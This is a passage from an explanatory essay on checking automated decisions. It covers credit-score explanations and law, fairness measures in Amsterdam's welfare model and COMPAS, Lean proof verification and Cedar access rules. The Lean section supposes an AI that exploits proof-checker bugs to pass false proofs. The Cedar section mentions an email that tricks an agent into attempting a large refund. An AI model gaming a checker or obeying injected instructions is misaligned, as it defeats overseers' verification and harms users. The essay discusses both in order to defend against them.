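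To test whether the worst-case theorem matters in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. SHAP predicted whether raising an input would raise or lower the output about as accurately as guessing. On tables of data, simpler methods that consider only small changes to the applicant's data could do better. The most reliable approach was to change the input, run the model again and see how the output changed.

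Shapley values describe how an applicant differs from the reference, and people go wrong when they treat that description as advice. This evidence does not show that Shapley values divide a score incorrectly.

Tests on lending models are more encouraging. FinRegLab, a US research organisation, worked with Stanford University researchers to test commercial and open-source explanation tools on underwriting models trained on credit records. Its report, *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022), found that some tools could reliably identify inputs that led to refusals, but that no tool was best for every task. As Shanklin and colleagues note, those tests used different criteria from theirs, so a good result shows only that a tool passed particular accuracy tests. The results are still good evidence that a careful lender can do much better than picking reasons at random, and that lenders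 should test a tool on their own models before relying on it.

### The case for models that need no explanation

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks lenders should avoid these problems by using interpretable models. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that an explanation that matched a model in every case could replace the model. An explanation that matches in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and applicants cannot tell which group they are in. She also argues that interpretable models are often as accurate as black-box models on tables of meaningful inputs, such as credit records.

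In 2018 FICO, the company behind the most widely used US credit scores, released data on home equity credit lines and invited researchers to build a complex model and explain it. Rudin's team instead entered an interpretable model and reported that it was about as accurate as the complex ones.

Her argument about the 90% is strongest against methods that imitate a complex model with a simpler one. Shapley values instead divide a real difference in scores exactly, and their faults come from how much they leave out. Interpretable models have problems too, as the two sets of reasons from one scorecard show. Overlapping inputs also affect them. Caraker and colleagues find that this problem is most extreme for Lasso, a kind of regression that keeps models simple by dropping inputs, because Lasso may give all the weight to one of two near-duplicates. The lender can then still read the model, but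 another training run might have produced different reasons.

Another reply is to accept some opacity in exchange for better predictions. In *Unpacking the Black Box* (2021), the economists Laura Blattner, Scott Nelson and Jann Spiess argue that restricting lenders to fully transparent models is inefficient if the best model is complex and the interests of lender and regulator are not too far apart. In that case, they argue, a well-designed audit of a complex model can serve the regulator better. Their argument is persuasive for the regulator, who can carry out an audit, but it gives applicants nothing they can check themselves.

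How much accuracy a lender would lose by using an interpretable model depends on which one it uses. *Machine Learning for Credit Scoring* (Dumitrescu et al., 2022) compared methods on four real credit datasets. Large collections of decision trees were more accurate than ordinary logistic regression, the usual basis for scorecards. Adding simple rules taken from very small trees made the regression significantly more accurate and competitive with the large collections, so a lender can recover much of the lost accuracy with a model that is still interpretable.

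These results may not hold for every lender. The FICO data, for example, consists of about two dozen summaries that a credit bureau had already prepared, so there are fewer patterns for a complex model to extract than there would be in thousands of raw transactions. Even a small gain can also be worth a lot of money to a large lender. A lender can measure the difference in performance by training both kinds of model on its own data, and regulators could reasonably ask to see the result before accepting that a complex model is necessary.

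### What the law requires

US law does not require lenders to use an interpretable model. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (CFPB, 2022) covers credit refusals based on complex algorithms. In a second circular, the CFPB told lenders not to tick inaccurate reasons on a sample form. It explained at the time that lenders must give specific reasons even when a black-box model makes them hard to identify (CFPB, 2023).

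The bureau withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other documents listed in its *Withdrawn Guidance*. Shanklin and colleagues point out that the statute and the official interpretation, which requires the "actual reasons", are still in force. Lenders therefore still have no exemption for complex models, but the bureau has withdrawn its plainest statement of that point. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that a 2026 rule removed the test for unintentional discrimination from Regulation B, effective July 21. The rule did not change the regulation's notice requirement.

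Some states are adding their own rules. Colorado's Department of Law has adopted AI rules that define financial services to include loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

In the European Union, the main rights come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have serious effects on a person. When it allows such a decision, the person can usually demand human intervention and contest the result. They can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

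Credit agencies used to argue that they only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. The EU Court of Justice rejected this in December 2023, in a case about the German agency SCHUFA. It ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise an applicant could have been unable to get an explanation from either company, because the lender did not know how the agency had calculated the score and the agency had not refused the loan.

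In February 2025 the same court ruled on what the agency must explain. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer was entitled to a clear account of the procedure and principles actually used on her data. Handing over a complex formula would not meet this requirement, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might. If the agency claims that an answer would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the customer's interests against the agency's.

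The EU's AI Act adds duties for the makers and users of "high-risk" systems, which include systems for assessing creditworthiness. The duties cover risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. They were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed them. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that they will apply to credit assessment from December 2, 2027, whether or not technical standards are ready by then.

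Systems already in use before that date fall under these duties only if their makers significantly change the design afterwards. *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) quotes critics who expect companies to rush products to market before the deadline. The exemption could last for years if a lender does not significantly change its scoring model. But credit models need updating as the economy and borrowers change, so these lenders may have to choose between an outdated model and the new duties. The GDPR rights apply in the meantime.

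### Whether a true reason is any use

An accurate notice can still mislead. The simulated applicant who used 53% of her card limits had held her oldest account for more than 24 years, but the age of her accounts was the second-largest factor against her when she was compared with the randomly chosen group. Sudjianto and Burakov had designed their formula so that people with new accounts are less risky when their card use is high. Because a US lender doesn't have to say how a factor counted, her notice could read "length of credit history", and she would naturally conclude that 24 years was too short.

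A notice can also omit the most useful fact. In the four-input example from Shanklin and colleagues, a two-reason notice would name delinquency and inquiries, which have values of 3 and 2.5. A short history and heavy use of credit limits together add 4, and correcting either one would remove all of it. If the credit bureau had recorded the applicant's card balance wrongly, this notice would give him no reason to check it.

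The lender could instead name the inputs that would improve the score most if changed alone, but that rule fails in other cases. For the applicant with both a bankruptcy and a recent default, the lender would name neither, because removing only one would leave the penalty in place. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purposes of the law favour a reference close to the pass mark, but they do not settle how to divide effects that inputs produce together.

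A better notice might give the reasons and also state a change that would have reversed the decision. For the applicant with 170 points, the lender could look up the points for using less than 20% of his credit limits. If that earned 62 points instead of 30, he would have 202 and pass. With a complex model, the lender can find such changes by running the model repeatedly on altered records. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this method, and the EU court suggested that something close to it might be enough.

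The search has to exclude changes nobody can make, such as opening an account ten years ago, and it may find several options that suit different people. Paying off a card could change other inputs, for example by using up the applicant's savings. The lender may also change its model or pass mark before the applicant reapplies, so the statement is reliable only about the decision already made.

Applicants have a better chance of contesting a decision when the data is wrong. Under a separate US law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the lender must disclose when it relied on information from outside sources. It must also disclose any credit score it used, with up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if the number of credit inquiries is among them. These factors explain the score and do not replace the reasons for the refusal. But the protection has gaps. According to PYMNTS's *Fed’s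 AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026), an applicant refused credit because of his rental history has different rights depending on how the lender obtained the record.

The notice helps the applicant less if the data is right and he objects to the rule itself. In one example from the CFPB's interpretation, a lender refuses credit because of the age of the applicant's car. The lender must disclose that reason even if the applicant may not see how it relates to repaying a loan, but the notice does not have to explain the connection or show that there is one.

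## Risk scores for welfare fraud and reoffending

Governments use scores much like those lenders use to decide whom to investigate, supervise or keep in jail. A person with a bad score cannot go elsewhere, as a loan applicant can, and can lose his privacy or freedom because of a mistake. Critics therefore ask whether the errors fall more heavily on some groups than others. That is hard to answer because reasonable measures of fairness conflict and officials never learn about all the fraud or crime.

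Amsterdam spent several years building Smart Check, a fair score for welfare applications, and let journalists examine it. COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict reoffending, is far less open to scrutiny, but the dispute over it produced the clearest mathematics on fairness in such scores.

### How Smart Check scored an application

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker checks the application and can pass it to investigators, who may demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). It republishes the main article from a joint investigation of the city's welfare AI project by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

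Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the main aim as keeping people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back. The city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

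Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a kind of interpretable model that learns a curve for each input showing how the risk changes with that input. To score an application, it took a value from each curve, added the values and converted the total into a score between 0 and 1. Smart Check had 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and also postcodes, which can indicate ethnicity. Applications that scored above 0.56 went for further investigation.

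The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. More than half of these had the label "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries. The city admitted that the label was partly subjective. If caseworkers had been quicker to find fault with one group's applications, the model could have learned to do the same.

### Four ways to measure one bias

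The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* compares the original model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants on four measures:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
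| Share of flagged applicants who did not need investigating (false discovery rate) | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those who did not need investigating (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants on three of these measures, but on the false discovery rate it looks biased against Dutch ones.

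The city chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This measure is also easier to calculate, because the city only has to find out which flagged applications were in order, whereas the false positive rate also requires knowing how many of the unflagged ones were. But the city's measure makes the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants look smaller. Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged according to this measure, and 70% more likely according to the false positive rate. The figures imply that only 40% of non-Dutch applicants did not need investigating, against 53% of Dutch applicants, so the model could wrongly flag a smaller share of the non-Dutch group.

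Applicants with a non-Western nationality were wrongly flagged most often, at almost twice the rate of those with a Western nationality, and men were 14% more likely to be wrongly flagged than women. The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few developers do. The caseworkers made the opposite errors, wrongly flagging Dutch people and women more often.

### Why COMPAS could be both biased and unbiased

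The same conflict between measures had caused a public dispute in the United States in 2016. COMPAS gives defendants a score from 1 to 10, partly from their answers to a questionnaire. Broward County in Florida used it mainly in deciding whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared the scores of 7,214 defendants there with their records over the next two years. The news organisation treated scores of 5 and above as flags and a new arrest as reoffending:

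| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged defendants who reoffended (positive predictive value, PPV) | 63% | 59% |
| Non-reoffenders flagged (false positive rate, FPR) | 45% | 23% |
| Reoffenders not flagged (false negative rate, FNR) | 28% | 48% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased because Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be flagged. In its *Response to ProPublica*, the maker, Northpointe (now equivant), objects that these error rates ignored the groups' different base rates of reoffending, and maintains that the score is equally accurate for both. The second row shows that a flag did mean roughly the same thing for both groups.

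Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both sides could be right about the numbers. Take a group of N people, of whom a share p reoffend:

1. The score flags pN(1 − FNR) of the people who reoffend.
2. These correct flags are a share PPV of all flags, so each one comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags on average.
3. The number of wrong flags is therefore pN(1 − FNR)(1 − PPV)/PPV.
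4. Dividing by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Suppose a risk score is used on two groups of 1,000 people each. In both groups, 60% of the people it flags reoffend, and it misses 30% of reoffenders. In the first group, 500 people reoffend. The score flags 350 of them and 233 of the other 500, a false positive rate of 47%. In the second group, 300 people reoffend. The score flags 210 of them and 140 of the other 700, a false positive rate of 20%. A person who will not reoffend is therefore more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group, even though the share of correct flags and the share of missed reoffenders are the same in both.

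The theorem applies when the base rates differ, some flags are wrong, and the score catches at least some reoffenders. Under those conditions, if flags are equally reliable in both groups, the false positive and false negative rates cannot both be equal. This is true however the score works and whether or not its designer meant to discriminate, and it also applies to a judge who sorts defendants into high and low risk by instinct. Chouldechova also cites a related theorem by Kleinberg and colleagues about the scores themselves, with no cut-off. If a given score means the same risk in both groups, the average score of people who reoffend and the average score of those who don't cannot both match across the groups.

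Base rates account for much of the gap in Broward County. If COMPAS had had the same PPV and false negative rate for both groups as it had for defendants overall, the formula would give false positive rates of 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. The real gap was wider because COMPAS missed a much smaller share of Black reoffenders than of white ones.

### What follows from the theorem

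equivant's reply shows that unequal error rates are not enough to prove that a score is distorted. It does not show that they are harmless. Chouldechova considers a simple rule that gives everyone with a high score the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. If the two penalties were a year apart, Black defendants in Broward County who would not have reoffended would serve about two and a half months more on average than white ones. If a high score instead brought help, such as drug treatment, the same errors would give them more of it. A statistical measure cannot decide whether a policy is fair without knowing what officials do with the score.

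Judges and defendants also have reasons to prefer different measures. A judge needs a flag to mean the same thing for every group of defendants, or she will misread it for one of them. A defendant who will not reoffend wants the same chance of avoiding a flag as anyone else who will not reoffend.

A designer who wants equal false positive rates has to accept either more missed reoffenders or flags that are more reliable for one group than for another. Chouldechova calculates that if flags stayed equally reliable, COMPAS would have to miss about 70% of Black reoffenders to lower the false positive rate for Black defendants to the rate for white defendants. She thinks it may sometimes be better to let the reliability of flags differ, for example by setting a separate cut-off for each group. Two defendants with the same score could then be treated differently because of their race, which many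 people would also call unfair. Eindhoven University of Technology's *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026) notes that lawyers and data scientists are often unsure how far such statistical measures match the legal test for discrimination.

Lighthouse Reports overstates the trade-off by comparing it to a game of whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias by one measure always increases it by another. The theorem rules out equality on every measure at once, but a more accurate score can narrow several gaps together. If 90% of flags in the example above were correct instead of 60%, the false positive rates would fall from 47% and 20% to about 8% and 3%. The first group's rate would still be more than twice the second's, but the difference would affect far fewer people. Neither COMPAS nor Smart Check was close to that accurate.

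### Correcting Smart Check and testing it on real applicants

Amsterdam tried to remove the bias by changing how much each past case counted in training. Suppose the data contained 100 Western applicants, 40 of whom needed investigating, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of whom did. The designers could multiply the weight of the 40 Western applicants who needed investigating and the 40 non-Western applicants who did not by 1.25, and multiply the weight of the other 120 by 0.83. In the weighted data, half of each group would then need investigating, so the model would no longer gain accuracy by using an input only as a clue to nationality.

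The city's reweighting followed this pattern and almost eliminated the difference in false positive share between Western and non-Western applicants. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But Lighthouse Reports found that the gap in the false discovery rate had grown, and that the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not examined, had grown too.

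The live pilot ran in spring and summer 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. Accounts of its design differ. Pulitzer Center's article describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports wrote that the model replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. According to the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, after an application was flagged, one investigator confirmed that it was worth investigating, a second investigated it, and an employee of another department made the final decision.

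The journalists report that the model flagged more applications than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right. The bias had also changed direction. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. The city's more favourable account on openresearch.amsterdam describes a model that seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and an inconclusive bias analysis.

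The two accounts of performance are hard to reconcile, but the disagreement about bias may be partly due to the pilot's small size. Suppose half the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men. If the rate for women were 22% higher, the model would have wrongly flagged 120 men and 146 women. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in twelve, and more often if there were fewer wrong flags overall. The city would have needed about 4,000 applications to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size.

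Lighthouse Reports suspects that the surplus of flags came from a cut-off that was too low, because problems were much more common in the training data than among real applicants. The original model flagged about 44% of Dutch applicants who needed investigating and 26% of those who did not. At those rates, 63% of flags would be correct if half of all applicants needed investigating, but only 11% would be if 7% did. The city could have raised the cut-off to reduce the number of flags, but the change in the direction of the bias is harder to explain.

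### What arrests and investigations miss

All these figures depend on knowing who really reoffended or filed a faulty application. The COMPAS data show only arrests. Chouldechova cites FBI statistics in which police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so some people with no new arrest probably did reoffend.

This problem matters more because police don't catch everyone at the same rate. Suppose half the people in each of two neighbourhoods reoffend, but police arrest 80% of the reoffenders in one, where they patrol heavily, and 50% in the other. The recorded base rates are then 40% and 25%. A score trained on these records would rate people in the first neighbourhood as higher risk. It could also pass equivant's test, because that test would compare its predictions with the same skewed arrest records. Under the theorem, the unequal error rates would follow from a difference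 in base rates that exists only in the records.

ProPublica also made an error in its data by applying the two-year cut-off only to people who did not reoffend, as Barenstein (2019) found in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*. Correcting this lowered the overall reoffending rate from 45% to 36% but had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds, but the base rates and the reliability of flags in the table above are too high.

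Welfare data depend even more on whom officials choose to examine. Smart Check learned only from people the city had already investigated. When the model didn't flag an application and nobody investigated it, any error in it went unrecorded. The city could estimate the missing errors by investigating a random sample of unflagged applications, which would also help to correct the training data. But it would then be investigating some people it did not suspect. Until 2007, Amsterdam visited every applicant at home, whether or not it suspected them.

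### A randomised trial with judges

Even an accurate score is useful only if it improves officials' decisions. The best-known randomised evidence comes from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, of the Public Safety Assessment, a simple points score for defendants awaiting trial. The judge saw the score in a randomly chosen set of cases. Kosuke Imai and colleagues reported in 2023 that seeing it had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. A later analysis of the trial found that the score did not make cash bail decisions significantly more accurate, and that following the score alone would have led to worse decisions than the judge's own.

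This evidence is a good reason not to assume that a score with some predictive value will improve decisions, although it comes from one county and a different score, so it does not show that COMPAS is useless. Amsterdam's pilot could not test whether Smart Check improved welfare decisions, because Smart Check scored all incoming applications. If the city had sent a random half to caseworkers as usual, it could have compared the two halves by the number of needless investigations and errors found.

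### The decision to stop

The people Smart Check was meant to help had opposed it from early on. In late 2021 the city presented its plan to the Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's personal data was disproportionate, and that treating age as a sign of fraud was discriminatory. It also objected to the lack of democratic control. The city removed age and some other inputs but carried on. Elected city councillors learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to start.

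Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, argued that reweighting by nationality could still leave the model unfair to, say, migrant women in certain neighbourhoods, and that such bias would be hard to detect. Each further division of the 1,600 applicants does leave fewer people to compare, which supports his point about detection. He also considered it wrong in principle to judge people by such predictions. Better data would not answer that objection, and it seems better procedures would not either, since a study described in Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* found that offering benefit recipients a right of appeal only slightly increased their trust in AI.

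In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot. It could continue only if the city was certain that the model did not discriminate, and the city could not be certain. He later said that he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias". City councillors endorsed the decision the following April. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for advice from the consultancy Deloitte.

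Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. At the pilot's pace, that would have provided roughly the 4,000 applications needed to detect a gap like the one between women and men. The extra testing would still not have met the city's condition, because no amount of testing can make anyone certain that a system never discriminates. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, points out that the city went back to caseworkers whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, agrees that the old process discriminates but does not see this as a reason to automate it.

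Berkers has the stronger argument about fairness, since the city held the model to a standard it did not apply to its staff. But the city had no convincing evidence that Smart Check would reduce needless investigations, so it had little reason to accept even a small risk of new discrimination. Harry Bodaar, a welfare adviser who had supported the project, now rules out using AI to assess applicants. Hilde Weerts, a fairness researcher in Eindhoven, still thinks such systems could work in some cases, but in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* she stresses the cost of building and running one properly.

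The public learned all this because Amsterdam was unusually open. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that the city shared its models and documents but could not legally share applicants' records. The journalists therefore sent their tests to city staff, who ran them on the real data and returned the totals. This protected applicants' privacy, but outsiders have to trust the totals. The city also could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results.

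COMPAS's formula is secret, so researchers have had to guess at it. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* tries to reconstruct it from public data and disputes some of ProPublica's claims about how it works. The analysis also suggests that many COMPAS scores may contain calculation errors, which defendants have little chance of noticing without the formula. The decisions of Amsterdam's caseworkers are not much easier to check. The city has promised a report on bias in those decisions, but by June 2025 it had postponed publication several times.

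## Answers and permissions checked by formal logic

Amsterdam could only find out whether Smart Check was right about an applicant by investigating them. Some other answers are much easier to check than to find. If someone offers two factors of a 300-digit number, anyone with a computer can check them by multiplying. The check works equally well whether the factors came from a mathematician, a guess or an AI that nobody understands.

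The AI proposes an answer with evidence in a fixed format, and a small, trusted program checks the evidence and rejects any answer whose evidence fails. People can therefore use the AI without trusting it. The method is most powerful in mathematics, where people can state the whole question in a formal language. Rules about who may use a computer system are almost as precise. A chatbot's answer is much harder to check this way because it first has to be translated into logic.

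### How Lean checks mathematics

Lean is a language for writing software and proofs. A user defines the objects, states a theorem and proves it, often with commands that search for the next step. Lean turns the proof into a complete chain of elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks each step against the rules of logic. The kernel should reject any mistake made by the tools that produced the chain, so those tools do not have to be reliable.

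Anthropic used Lean to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. A team of Claude agents wrote 13 million lines in eleven days. People wrote one line, the statement of the theorem. A reader who trusts Lean has to check that line and the definitions it uses, but not the proof.

People still have to read the statement carefully. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives a version of Fermat's theorem that looks right but says "natural numbers" instead of "positive whole numbers". Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This mistake is harmless because nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that makes the statement trivially true is more dangerous. If the statement required n to be at least 3 and also,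 by mistake, at most 2, the theorem would apply to no numbers and a trivial proof would pass.

Some statements are too long to check at a glance. The company Axiom Math has formalised the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of a large area of algebra. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked all of them carefully. He considers the proof the best evidence that the definitions are right. If a definition had left a group off the list, the theorem would be false and the proof would have failed. This reasoning does not rule out a definition that is too broad, because a list that includes too much can still be complete.

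### What the 2026 results show

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, about 45% of them with Lean code. It withdrew three the next day. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated a central argument and a construction on which two of the manuscripts depended. OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair proofs or correct claims.

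None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had Lean code. This is to be expected if checking works, but it is weak evidence because the same sign error caused all three withdrawals. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some of the unchecked proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones.

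Lean code does not always prove a paper's main result. Xena counts 290 theorems with code, but for about 38 of them, or one in eight, the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary, so the main result is unchecked. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise.

The most thorough check so far followed on November 20, when Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean. Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later, after answering four questions:

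1. Is the formal statement correct? It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it and got the same result.
3. Does the code prove that statement, and not one that merely looks like it? Two independent tools compared the two and found an exact match.
4. Is the proof valid? Lean's kernel and several checkers written by other people, in different programming languages, all accepted it.

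Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also confirmed that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, the basic assumptions of its logic. Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, or add a new axiom and build on it, but either would appear in the list of axioms the proof relies on.

### When the checker is wrong

The checker is also software, and in 2026 people found serious bugs in it. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about number sequences, which Lean accepted because of a bug in its kernel. According to the developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, another researcher reduced the disproof to a short proof that false is true three days later, and the developers published a fix an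 hour after his report.

Running a second checker is the usual defence, since two programs written separately are unlikely to share a bug. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* gives this as a reason to trust the Riemann proof. However, a separate checker, nanoda, did not have the July bug but had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both, as Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) explains. Independent checkers therefore protect well against accidents, but less well against an attacker who can study them all.

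An AI under pressure to produce a proof might become such an attacker. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, advises users to treat unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug unless someone asked it to. He built con-leche, one of the checkers used on the Riemann proof. It comes with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem, provided that standard set theory is consistent.

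Another false proof bypassed the kernel. Lean can run a calculation as compiled code, which is faster, and accept the result as an axiom. The security company Trail of Bits found a text-handling function that gave one answer by Lean's logical definition and another when compiled. Its *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) uses this contradiction to "prove" Fermat's theorem in a few lines. The proof's list of axioms revealed its use of compiled code. The Riemann proof was built with an affected version of Lean, but it uses only the standard axioms, so it could not have relied on this flaw.

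### A proof without a matching explanation

Lean can show that a theorem is true without checking the published explanation. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, illustrate this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a wrong proof, which factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for a Lean version. At x = 0 this product is −1, while the original expression is 1. ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so Lean never checked the argument in the original proof.

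They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns equations for fluid flow. In one estimate, the written paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives, while the Lean code needs five, so the code proves a weaker estimate, and by a different route. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. Mathematicians can therefore rely on the theorem, but they still have to referee the paper before using its intermediate results.

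OpenAI's work on Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, raised a different problem. Its model proved that the theory exists in a certain mathematical sense. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* argues that the official description of the prize problem does not accept this weak kind of existence unless the solver also proves further properties. A proof checker cannot settle that dispute, which is about whether the theorem answers the original question.

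### Proving what access rules allow

Companies face a similar task when deciding which employees and programs may read a file or make a payment. Each rule can be simple, but nobody can try every possible request to see what a long list of rules allows.

Cedar is a language for such rules that Amazon released in 2023. It refuses every request that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids something overrides any rule that permits it. Suppose an online shop has three rules:

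1. Permit support staff to issue refunds of up to $200.
2. Permit managers to issue any refund.
3. Forbid everyone to refund an order they placed themselves.

Let S mean that the person is on the support staff, M that he is a manager, O that the order is his own, and x the amount in dollars. The system allows a refund exactly when

((S and x ≤ 200) or M) and not O.

The shop wants to know whether anyone except a manager can refund more than $200. An analysis tool adds the conditions "x > 200" and "not M" to the formula and passes it to a solver, a program that looks for values that satisfy all the conditions. Rule 1 cannot apply because x is too large, and rule 2 cannot apply because the person is not a manager. No values satisfy the formula, so only managers can refund more than $200, and this holds for every such amount and every current or future employee. If the shop asks instead whether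 a refund can exceed $1,000, the solver finds a counterexample, such as a manager refunding $1,001 on someone else's order, and the shop has to decide whether it meant to allow that.

The solver handles numbers and text as well as true-or-false conditions. Such problems can be extremely hard in the worst case, like the neural network problems that Reluplex solves, but access rules are usually much simpler. Cedar's designers also left out loops and other features that would make rules hard to analyse.

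Zelkova, an older Amazon tool, applies the same method to the access policies of Amazon's cloud services. It can compare two policies by searching for a request that one allows and the other refuses. If the shop changed rule 1 to permit larger refunds for damaged goods, comparing the old and new versions would produce a request that only the new one allows, perhaps a $500 refund for a broken television. Amazon uses Zelkova to warn customers whose policies would open their stored files to the public. In 2022, Amazon said Zelkova was running a billion solver queries a day.

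Koomullil (2026), in *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory*, notes that Amazon verifies Cedar in Lean and that Cedar decides requests in under a millisecond. The proofs are about a model of Cedar written in Lean, while customers run a separate program written for speed. Amazon's engineers check that the two agree by sending millions of random requests to both and comparing the answers. They reported in 2024 that writing the proofs had revealed four bugs and random testing 21 more. The proofs cover every request to the model, but the evidence that the customers' program matches the model comes from testing.

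The specification can also have gaps. The three rules don't stop a support worker from issuing two $150 refunds on the same order. Each request is within the limit, so the proof about refunds over $200 remains correct even though the worker pays out $300.

These rules are useful for AI agents because they operate outside the model. In December 2025 Amazon announced a service that applies Cedar rules whenever an agent tries to use a tool, such as a payment system. An email that tricks the agent into attempting a $5,000 refund cannot change the rule that blocks the refund. The rule would still allow a $150 refund to the wrong customer. Like the monitor in a Simplex architecture, it limits the harm an agent can do but does not improve the agent's choices.

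### Checking a chatbot against a written policy

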